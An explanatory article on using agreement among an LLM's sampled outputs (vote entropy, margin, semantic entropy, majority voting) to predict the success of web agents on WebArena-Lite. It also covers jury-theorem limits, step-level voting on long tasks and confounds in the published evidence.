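# Agreement among sampled outputs as a predictor of success on long agent tasks

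## What is being counted when sampled outputs agree or disagree?

Agreement among sampled outputs is a measure of how uncertain a language model is about what to say or do. To measure it, researchers give the model the same input several times, group the equivalent outputs, and count how many fall into each group. Nine matching outputs out of ten suggest that the model is more certain than if the ten were spread across five different responses. Researchers first used this method on questions with short answers, and more recently on agents, which are systems in which a language model works through a task over many steps by clicking, typing and reading the results. They hope that disagreement will identify the attempts that are likely to fail. Whether it does depends partly on which of two quite different things they sample from the agent, and on how they turn the counts into a score, which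 can be done in several ways.

### Why one input gives several outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. If the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the same input should give the same text each time. In most uses, the software instead draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and one unusual draw near the beginning can change the rest of the text. A complete output drawn this way is a *sample*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

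How much the samples vary depends on the *temperature* setting. A low temperature concentrates the draws on likely tokens, and a high one spreads them out. At temperature zero the samples are all identical, so their agreement carries no information. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that raising the temperature on trivia questions made the samples more varied but less accurate, and that disagreement predicted errors best at an intermediate value of 0.5. Agreement therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, and a nine-to-one split at one temperature need not mean the same as a nine-to-one split at another.

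### The agent loop and WebArena

An agent repeats this sampling in a loop. The software shows the model the task, a record of what has happened so far and an *observation* of the current situation, such as the contents of a web page. The model replies with an *action*. The software executes it and shows the model a new observation that reflects the result. One pass through this loop is a *step*, and a complete attempt at a task is a *run*, also called a rollout or trajectory.

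*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests such agents on working websites that researchers can host on their own machines: an online shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab site for software projects and the back office of an online store. It also includes a map, a copy of Wikipedia and a few other tools. The observation contains the page's address, the open tabs and the page content, often as a numbered list of elements. If the list includes "[1582] Add to Cart", the action *click [1582]* presses that button. Other actions type text, scroll, go back or switch tabs, and a *stop* action ends the run and submits an answer if the task calls for one.

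Each of the 812 tasks comes with a program that checks whether the run succeeded, whatever route the agent took. If the task is a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one. When the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, only the exact string "Samantha Jones" passes. When it is to give walking and driving times between two places, a second language model checks whether the answer means the same as the reference, so "2h58min" and "2:58" both pass. If the task is to change something, the program inspects the website. For example, when the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks for the right forum in the address and the words "a car in NYC" in the text. Some tasks are impossible by design, such as finding a contact number that the shop does not list, and their expected answer is "N/A".

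Running 812 tasks many times is expensive. In *VisualAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) selected 165 of them, left out those that span several websites, and repaired 30 or 39 faulty ones (the paper gives both numbers). One repair replaced a wrong reference answer about a store's top search terms, and others relaxed the requirement for an exact string. The resulting benchmark, WebArena-Lite, is used in the main step-level study of web agents.

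The repairs did not make the checks fully reliable. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed runs that the automatic check had failed, from agents built on GPT 5.5 in four configurations. Counting the successes that the check had missed raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the worst configuration, the check accepted 43 of the 165 tasks and the reviewers accepted 57, so about a quarter of the true successes had been labelled as failures. The reviewers looked only at failures, so the audit does not measure how often a run passes without having done the job. For a study of agreement, this means that some runs that look like confident failures actually succeeded. If the mislabelling is unrelated to agreement, the measured link between agreement and success will be weaker than the real one.

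### Sampling one step or the whole run

One can sample several actions at a single step inside the agent's loop. The software stops at the current page, samples, say, ten actions from the model, and executes one of them. *Step-level agreement* is the extent to which the sampled actions match. The extra samples don't affect the website, but they can use a lot of computation. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026), agents took roughly 8 to 12 steps per task on WebArena-Lite and used about 96,000 tokens per task with one sample per step and 920,000 with ten.

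One can also let the agent attempt the whole task several times and compare the runs by their final answers or by the actions along the way. This is *run-level agreement*, and it more often requires resetting the environment. If the first run deletes a product review, the second finds no review to delete unless the website has been returned to its starting state. Many tasks only read information and need no reset. WebArena's sites run in Docker containers, which are self-contained packages of software and data, and Zhou and colleagues report that discarding one and starting a fresh copy takes between a few seconds and a minute. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) states that the containers for VisualWebArena, a benchmark that adds images to WebArena, must be reset before each new evaluation, and that some tasks need a reset of their own.

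Outside a benchmark, the environment often can't be reset between runs. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points to agents that make costly bookings, modify databases or issue irreversible commands. Running a flight-booking agent ten times to see whether its outputs agree is impractical, because each run could book another flight.

Step-level and run-level samples also hold different things fixed. Ten actions sampled at one step share the same history. If the agent opened the wrong menu three steps earlier, all ten start from that menu, and their agreement concerns only what to do next. Whole runs share only the task and the starting page. After their actions first differ, two runs are usually on different pages, so comparing their fifth actions may mean comparing actions chosen in different situations. For this reason, some work on whole runs measures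 agreement only at matched states.

### From votes to a number

Suppose *N* samples fall into groups, with *n*(*a*) samples in group *a*. The *vote distribution* is the set of shares

*p*(*a*) = *n*(*a*) / *N*.

Lee and colleagues reduce it to two numbers. *Vote entropy* is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*),

where the sum runs over the groups that received at least one vote. It is zero when all samples coincide and can never exceed ln *N*, which is 2.30 for ten samples. *Vote margin* is

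Δ = *p*₁ − *p*₂,

the share of the largest group minus the share of the second largest. A further measure, *pairwise agreement*, is the chance that two different samples, picked at random from the *N*, fall in the same group:

*A* = Σ *n*(*a*)[*n*(*a*) − 1] / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

Long texts rarely match exactly, so one can instead score how similar each pair is and average the scores. Kuhn and colleagues used this as a baseline for their own method.

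In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the task was to find meat substitutes in an online grocery store. At one step, nine of the ten sampled actions were to scroll down. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230, or 0.33, and the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Ten samples form 45 pairs, of which 36 match, so pairwise agreement is also 0.8. A hypothetical disputed step might have five votes for opening a report, three for using the search box and two for scrolling. The entropy would then be 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03, and the margin would be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Fourteen of the 45 pairs would match, so pairwise agreement would be 0.31.

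| Split of ten votes | Largest share | Entropy | Margin | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 5 / 3 / 2 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

The measures can rank cases differently. In the last two rows, the most popular action has half the votes. The scattered vote is more uncertain by entropy, but the tie is more uncertain by margin. When the action is chosen by counting votes, the tie is the harder case, because the scattered vote still has a clear leader over five rivals with one vote each.

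Ten samples, and especially five, also give only a rough estimate of how often a model would choose an action. If a model would choose an action 80% of the time, all five samples will contain that action about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so unanimity among five samples doesn't establish that the model would choose it nearly every time.

To score a whole run from its steps, Lee and colleagues average over its *T* steps:

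*H*(run) = (1/*T*) Σ *H*ₜ,

and likewise for the margin. An average can bury one decisive step among many routine ones. Oh and colleagues describe other rules, among them keeping only the most uncertain step.

Step-level and run-level uncertainty have an exact relation if entropy is the measure. Oh and colleagues treat a run as a chain of random draws, first an action *Aᵢ* given the past, then an observation *Oᵢ* given the action and the state of the environment. The uncertainty *U* of the run is then a sum:

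*U*(run) = *U*(start) + Σ [*U*(*Aᵢ* | past) + *U*(*Oᵢ* | *Aᵢ*, state)].

In WebArena the task and the starting page are fixed and the websites respond deterministically, so the first term and the observation terms are zero. All the variation among runs then comes from the actions chosen at individual steps. But each remaining term averages over every history the agent might have reached, whereas sampling along one run covers a single history. For example, if an agent splits evenly between two actions at the first of ten steps and is unanimous at the other nine, its votes along one run show disagreement at only one step, even though half of its runs follow one path and half follow another.

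### Which outputs count as the same

All of these numbers depend on a decision about which outputs match. That decision was easy in the method that made voting popular, because the final answers came from a fixed set and any two either matched or did not. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled up to 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took the most frequent final answer, a method they called *self-consistency*. One of their problems asks how far apart Henry's two stops were on a 60-mile ride if he stopped after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40, while two sampled chains did the arithmetic differently and both reached the correct answer, 25. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and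 colleagues also found that the share of samples that gave the winning answer correlated with accuracy, and suggested using that share to estimate uncertainty.

Agreement is harder to count in free text because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. The entropy is 0.94 if each wording counts separately, but 0.33 if the first two are merged. The example comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who proposed *semantic entropy*, which puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other and then computes the entropy of the groups. A smaller language model classifies whether one answer implies another. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand, its classifications were correct 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. This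 first version weighted each group by the probabilities the answering model had assigned to its tokens, which many commercial providers do not disclose. Farquhar and colleagues added a version that needs only the number of answers in each group, which is the vote entropy defined above, computed after grouping.

The same difficulty arises whenever an agent's action contains text. An agent that has found nothing may stop with "N/A" in one sample and "Not found" in the next, and a naive count treats one decision as two. Lee and colleagues use another language model call to group equivalent candidates. The model compares only actions of the same type on the same page element, and they instruct it to keep candidates separate when in doubt. For example, "apple store" and "apple id login" are different searches.

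They also ran an ablation, removing the grouping to see what it contributed. On GoBrowse, another collection of web tasks, the agent simply executed the most popular action at every step. Its success rate was 83.3% with either one or eight samples per step, then fell to 81.8% with 16 and 80.1% with 32. They attribute the drop to equivalent actions splitting the vote, which lets a minority action win. With grouping, the success rate was 84.5% with eight samples.

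That explanation is plausible, but the figures support it less firmly than the paper suggests. With grouping, 16 samples gave 82.1%, still below the single-sample result, and there is no grouped result for 32. GoBrowse has 341 tasks in this study, so the whole fall from 83.3% to 80.1% is about eleven tasks. Grouping makes sense even without this evidence, because an ungrouped count mixes differences in wording with differences in decisions, and it is hard to see why wording should be related to success.

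Grouping outputs also introduces errors. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model, asked when a television service launched, answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Their method put these answers in separate groups and so measured uncertainty where there was probably none. But merging answers too freely hides real disagreement. How fine the groups should be depends on the task, since the exact day matters to an agent that books flights but hardly matters in a trivia quiz.

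### Ranking and calibration

Once each run has an agreement score, we can test how well the score predicts success. A score can rank runs accurately by their chance of success but be inaccurate as a probability of success, or the reverse.

The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two successful runs have agreement scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed runs have 0.7 and 0.4, the success scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and question set, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 in telling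 wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

A confidence estimate is *calibrated* if it matches the probability of being correct (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*). One can check this by grouping cases with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that were correct. If 100 runs have a confidence of about 0.8 and 80 of them succeed, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 50 succeed, it is overconfident by about 30 percentage points.

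A score can rank runs well without being calibrated, and the reverse is also true. A score of 0.99 for every success and 0.95 for every failure ranks perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because runs scored 0.95 never succeed. A score that gives every run 0.4, on a benchmark where 40% of runs succeed, is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Entropy is not a probability, since it grows with uncertainty and can exceed 1. The largest vote share resembles a probability, but at a single step it is a share of votes for the next action, while success depends on the whole run. If an agent had an independent 0.9 chance of acting correctly at each of ten steps, and any mistake made the run fail, it would finish about 35% of its tasks.

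## Why would agreement be evidence of a correct answer?

Agreement among a model's sampled outputs is evidence of a correct answer only if the answers the model gives most often are usually right. That may well be true for a given model and kind of task, but sampling the same model again can't test it, because more samples only show how often the model gives each answer.

### What repeated samples estimate

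With the input and the settings fixed, a model has a definite probability of giving each possible answer. Samples are independent draws from that distribution. As their number grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability, and the winner of the vote is almost certain to be the answer the model gives most often. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a proof of this with a rate. If the top answer's probability exceeds the runner-up's by γ, and the model can give *m* different answers, then a vote among *N* samples returns the top answer with probability at least

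1 − (*m* − 1) e^(−*N*γ²/2).

For two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the gap γ is 0.2, and 150 samples are enough for the more probable answer to win the vote at least 95% of the time. The formula does not take into account whether that answer is correct. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) states that if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the right one gets more votes falls toward zero as the number of samples grows.

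There is still a decent reason to expect the most common answer to be right. In arithmetic, different slips lead to different wrong totals, while sound derivations all end at the same number, as in Wang and colleagues' cycling problem. But this reasoning depends on mistakes being spread across different answers. A misleading menu label, or a misconception that is common in the training text, can lead most samples to the same mistake, making the most common answer wrong. How often that happens depends on the model and the task, so one has to measure it.

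### How precise a small sample is

Even the model's own preference is hard to estimate from a handful of samples. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Let the agreement share be the fraction of *N* runs that give the most common answer. With confidence 1 − δ, it lies within

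ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*N* )

of the true probability of the model's top answer. At 95% confidence ε is 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. With three runs the bound is empty, since the share can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To get ε down to 0.1 takes 185 runs.

The inequality doesn't use the observed votes, so its bound is looser than necessary when they are unanimous. If the true probability of the top answer were 0.74, ten runs would all give that answer only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049). Ten out of ten is therefore fair evidence that the probability is above 0.74. By the same calculation, twenty out of twenty is fair evidence that it is above 0.86, but three out of three only that it is above 0.37.

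Mehta's proof also has a small gap. It applies the inequality to the model's most probable answer, but the agreement share is measured on whichever answer was most common in the sample. Three runs with three different answers give an agreement share of 0.33 even if no answer has a true probability above 0.05, so small samples overstate agreement on average.

The bound also requires that runs be independent and face the same situation. Mehta's agents searched a collection of documents that no run could alter. Mehta notes that a shared database modified by earlier runs would violate this assumption, and WebArena's shop has this problem unless someone resets it between runs.

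### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical form to the idea that more votes bring a group closer to the truth. He considered a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of the result. If each voter is right with the same probability *p* above 1/2, independently of the others, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and tends to 1. With *p* = 0.6, a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, the figures are 25% and 2%.

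When agreement among a language model's samples fails as evidence of a correct answer, the assumption at fault may be competence rather than independence. The samples all come from one model and read one page, much as jurors all hear the same witness. If the witness is lying, jurors who never speak to each other can still err together. One can recover independence by holding the shared causes fixed. Given this witness and this testimony, learning that one juror is wrong gives no further information about whether another is. But each juror must then be more often right than wrong under every such set of circumstances, including the one with the convincing liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, since holding more shared causes fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that voters are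 always competent.

Repeated sampling is an extreme case of this. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that responses drawn from one fixed model, under the same prompt and settings, are independent. Whether a majority vote helps then depends on *p*, the model's probability of answering the given item correctly. If *p* is below 1/2, each extra sample makes the majority more likely to be wrong, even though the samples are independent. The vote split can't be used to detect this, because swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves the distribution of splits unchanged. For example, a nine-to-one vote is just as likely when the model is right 10% of the time as when it is right 90% of the time.

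If one did know *p*, one could say exactly what a unanimous vote was worth. With two options, Sasahara and colleagues give the probability that *N* unanimous votes are right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*N*).

For *p* = 0.6, a unanimous answer is right with probability 88% when there are five votes and 99.97% when there are twenty. If the panel is divided, the majority's lead replaces *N* in the formula. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time split eight to six, and the majority is right with probability 0.845, the same as when two such advisers agree. Calculating any of these figures requires the value of *p* for the particular question, but people usually have only an average over many questions.

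### A hundred tasks

A model's average accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy on a particular question. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.95 on 60 tasks and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.95 on another 15. On the remaining 25, its answers are scattered over ten equally likely options, one of them right. With one sample per task, the model is correct on about 60 of the 100 tasks.

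If we sample each task five times and keep only those on which all five samples match, we keep a task from either concentrated group with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774 and almost never keep a scattered task.

| Tasks | Number | Expected unanimous, 5 samples | Expected unanimous, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer at 0.95 | 60 | 46.4 | 21.5 |
| One wrong answer at 0.95 | 15 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Scattered answers | 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
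| Share of unanimous tasks that are right | | 80% | 80% |

Agreement raises accuracy here from 60% to 80% by filtering out the scattered tasks. Five samples already do nearly all of that filtering. Going to twenty removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so accuracy stays at 80%. Applying the formula for unanimous votes to the average accuracy of 0.6 would instead give 88% for five samples and nearly 100% for twenty.

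The 80% is 60/(60 + 15), so it depends on the mix of tasks. If five tasks had a concentrated wrong answer instead of fifteen, 92% of unanimous answers would be correct, and if thirty did, 67% would be. The votes on any one unanimous task would look the same in all three cases.

It also matters how concentrated the wrong answers are compared with the right ones. Suppose the model gives its most common wrong answer to a task with probability 0.8 instead of 0.95. A unanimous answer is then right 90% of the time with five samples and 99% with twenty, because the samples are less likely to all agree on a wrong answer. If the probability is 0.99, the figures are 76% and 64%, so extra samples make unanimity less trustworthy. Collecting more samples therefore helps to the extent that a model is less consistent in its errors than in its correct answers, which is not mathematically guaranteed.

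Later versions of the jury theorem allow for misleading questions of this sort. In one version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters' competence varies with the circumstances but is more often high than low. Larger groups still have more reliable majorities, but that reliability approaches a limit below 1: the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti et al., 2025) reaches a similar limit for language models, with the highest accuracy of a very large ensemble depending only on how deceptive the questions are. Using different models as voters doesn't remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models voting unanimously were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their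 votes were independent.

### Voting at every step of a long task

Small error rates compound over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one error ruins the run, then all *T* steps succeed with probability *p*^*T*. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693.

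Voting at each step can counteract this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. At each step, the system sampled moves until one was *k* votes ahead of every other, and then made that move.

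With two options, the right one wins this race with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*),

which is the unanimity formula again with the lead *k* in place of *N*. The reason is a symmetry. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right option *k* ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong option *k* ahead. The original contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image, and those are the odds that the right option wins.

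At *p* = 0.9, an agent that took its first sample at each step would have practically no chance of completing 1,000 steps. With a required lead of *k* = 3, each step succeeds with probability 0.9986 and the whole task with probability 25%. With *k* = 5, the whole task succeeds 98% of the time, using about six votes per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so for a 90% chance of success at *p* = 0.9, a thousand steps need *k* = 5 and a million need *k* = 8.

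All of that depends on *p* staying above 1/2. At a step where the right option has *p* = 0.3, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but the race with *k* = 5 picks the right option only 1.4% of the time. If one step in a thousand is like this, no choice of *k* raises the chance of finishing above about 3%, because a small *k* leaves too many errors at the ordinary steps and a large *k* makes failure at the bad step nearly certain. The length of the race doesn't identify the bad step either, because it has the same average, about twelve votes, whether *p* is 0.3 or 0.7.

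Two options are the worst case for a given *p*, because all the probability of error then falls on one wrong answer. If the right move has probability 0.4 and six wrong ones have 0.1 each, voting still favours the right one. Meyerson and colleagues' general condition is that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one at any step.

Their puzzle met that condition. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, they completed all the moves without an error at *k* = 3. Typical responses were wrong about once in a thousand steps. If the error rate were the same at every step, the formula would give a 35% chance of a perfect run at *k* = 2 and 99.9% at *k* = 3. They also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long responses tended to be confused. This barely lowered the average error rate, but it reduced the number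 of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. That number had been well above what a uniform error rate would predict.

A few steps remained much harder than the rest, for no apparent reason. The hardest took 18 votes. In the sampled responses that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the right answer moves disk 2 from the third peg. Two wrong responses mistook the bottom disk on that peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move, but wrote down different positions for the disks afterward. The system counted them as separate candidates because it required both the move and the resulting position to match exactly. Grouping by move alone would have pooled their votes against the right answer. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing as more samples were drawn, but the case shows that independent samples can make the same mistake even on a simple puzzle.

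### What web tasks lack

The puzzle had several properties that make votes easy to interpret, and a web task usually has none of them.

Every step of the puzzle had exactly one right move, and the prompt gave the model the strategy for finding it. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk to the next peg in a fixed order. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. By contrast, an agent looking for the customer with the most cancelled orders on a shopping site might open a report or filter the list of orders, and either could work. An even split between these actions would be harmless, but voting could take a long time to settle it. If voting continued until one action led by five, two equally good actions, each with probability 0.45, would take between 25 and 30 votes. The agent must also come up with the strategy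 itself. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately left that out, and they expect steps that require a new idea to involve some uncertainty that voting can't remove.

The model also knew the complete state of the puzzle, because each prompt listed the position of every disk. A web agent sees only a page, which may not show whether the site saved a form, or that the relevant order is on the next page of results. In the formal model of Oh and colleagues, the environment's state includes a database that the agent can observe only in part, through the tools it calls. All ten samples at a step lack the same information, and if they fill the gap with the same plausible guess, they will agree.

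Finally, mistakes in the puzzle could not build up in the model's input, because each call received the previous move and the current position without the million-step history. Web agents usually carry a record of their earlier actions, and there is direct evidence that a record containing errors can make a model perform worse.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. Each model was given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

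To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the history of the model's answers at a chosen rate. They then measured whether the model added correctly at turn 100, starting from the previous total even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models stayed close to perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell, including for models with more than 200 billion parameters. They call this *self-conditioning*. Because they controlled the errors, the experiment separates the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a long input, which comparing unaltered runs could not do.

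The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Keeping only the most recent turns in the input also helped, which is consistent with the success of very short prompts on the puzzle. Sinha and colleagues found only a marginal gain from taking a majority vote at each turn with Gemma3 12B.

Self-conditioning matters for agreement at a single step because all the samples share the same history. An earlier error can lower *p* for all of them at once, and if *p* drops so far that one wrong action becomes the most likely, taking more samples only makes that action more likely to win the vote. Self-conditioning also makes the compounding calculation unreliable. Suppose 20% of runs go wrong at the first of ten steps and never recover, while the other 80% make no mistakes. Average accuracy per step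 is 0.8, so *p*^*T* predicts that 11% of runs will succeed, but 80% do. The formula can also underestimate success because some errors are recoverable. Web agents, for example, can often press the back button.

It is less certain whether self-conditioning is common in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They judged this from descriptions of the runs and did not test it by changing the history, and an agent may repeat a bad search because it has no better idea. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rephrasing its query and paging through irrelevant results. If the history makes another search the most likely next action, samples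 taken inside such a loop could agree almost perfectly at every step even though the run fails.

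## Does disagreement at each step separate successful web tasks from failed ones?

In the main study of web agents, sampled actions disagreed more, on average, in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. But the study does not show how well disagreement predicts which individual runs will fail, and the two groups differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap.

### The agent and its votes

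Lee and colleagues built their agent on gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The model reads each page as simplified HTML, writes out its reasoning, and calls one of eight tools, which let it click, type, hover, scroll, choose from a dropdown menu, search, go back, or exit with an answer. It doesn't see earlier pages again, so it has to rely on what it wrote about them.

They sampled between 3 and 20 candidate actions at each step, grouped the equivalent ones, and computed the entropy and margin of the vote. In the simplest version, the agent then executed the most popular action. They ran most WebArena-Lite experiments three times with different random seeds. They also tested the agent on 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. Runs on that benchmark average 17.4 steps.

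With ten samples per step on WebArena-Lite, all ten agreed (zero entropy) on about 40% of steps. About 49% of steps had a "normalized" entropy above 0.6, and about a tenth fell in between. Lee and colleagues conclude that steps come in two kinds, routine and contentious.

The 49% figure makes the disagreement sound more severe than it was. Normalized entropy usually means entropy divided by its maximum, which is ln 10 for ten samples. But the most popular action received 76.2% of the votes on average, so average entropy on that scale can't exceed 0.33, and the reported average is 0.474. The reported values must therefore be on another scale, perhaps plain entropy or entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of distinct actions at that step. A seven-to-three vote is above 0.6 on both of those scales (0.61 and 0.88), so the contentious steps include some at which seven of the ten samples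 agreed. Even excluding unanimous steps, the most popular action averaged about 60% of the votes.

A typical run takes 8 to 12 steps, and four to six of them are contentious, so one contentious step is only weak evidence that the run will fail. If step-level agreement does predict failure, the prediction must depend on how many contentious steps a run has or how much the samples disagree at those steps.

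### How far apart are the two groups?

Lee and colleagues separated the runs by outcome and plotted average entropy and margin at each step. Failed runs consistently had higher entropy and lower margins, and the gap widened at later steps. Lee and colleagues also say that disagreement spikes at pivotal decisions and the spikes are larger or more frequent in failed runs. However, they don't describe an independent way to identify pivotal decisions.

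This is a comparison of group averages. The paper reports that entropy and margin correlate with success, but its text gives no correlation coefficient and no AUROC for predicting a task's outcome. It sorts tasks by average entropy only to find out when an extra model call helps choose the action.

Successful and failed runs can differ in average entropy whether entropy predicts success almost perfectly or barely at all. Suppose that each run's average entropy is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation among successes and failures. If the two means are 0.2 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.56, barely better than guessing. At one standard deviation it is 0.76, and at two it is 0.92. With several hundred runs, even the 0.2 gap could appear as two separate lines on a plot of averages. The published evidence therefore shows the direction of the relationship on WebArena-Lite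 but not its strength.

### Hard tasks and long runs

A hard task could cause both disagreement and failure. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the tasks are easy, with an average entropy of 0.3 and an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with an average entropy of 0.7 and a 20% success rate. If entropy is unrelated to which runs of a given task succeed, successful runs will have an average entropy of 0.38 and failed runs 0.62. The AUROC will be 0.80 over all runs but 0.5 among runs of any one task.

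Whether this matters depends on how the signal is used. A signal that only detects hard tasks would be enough for someone deciding which tasks to hand to a human, although a method that takes less compute might do as well, such as asking a model to rate the task's difficulty before the agent starts. But such a signal would be useless for choosing the best of several attempts at the same task. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would test whether disagreement detects more than difficulty. Lee and colleagues have three runs per task on WebArena-Lite, enough for at least a rough comparison, but they don't report one.

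Failed runs also tend to be longer. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (Zhang, Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of agents that operate browsers and desktop software. On WebArena tasks, the best agent's failed runs had a median of 15.5 decisions, compared with ten for its successful runs. As a result, the 26% of tasks it failed produced 38% of all its decisions. For a smaller version of the agent, failed tasks produced just over half of all decisions. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), another study of such agents, success rates fell as runs got longer for models of every size, and fell faster on harder benchmarks.

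This affects each of Lee and colleagues' measures differently. Their histograms pool all steps, so if their agent behaves like these ones, failed runs are overrepresented. The run averages could mislead if disagreement rises with the step number in every run, regardless of outcome. If entropy were 0.3 for the first ten steps and 0.7 after that, a ten-step success would average 0.3 and a twenty-step failure 0.5, even though the two runs were identical over the first ten steps.

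The step-by-step plots avoid that problem by comparing runs at the same step number, but the set of runs being compared changes as some finish. By step 15, many successful runs have ended, and those still going are unusual. They may be on difficult tasks with a lot of disagreement, which would narrow the gap between the groups, or on long but routine tasks, such as filling in many form fields, which would widen it. One could check by comparing only runs of similar length, or only the early steps that nearly every run reaches.

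### Disagreement after the mistake

If the failure came first and caused the disagreement, we would also expect the gap in disagreement between failed and successful runs to widen at later steps. An agent that has ended up on the wrong part of a site may have no good next action, so its samples scatter over several poor ones. Disagreement could then still help decide when to stop a run that has already gone wrong, but it wouldn't predict the failure beforehand.

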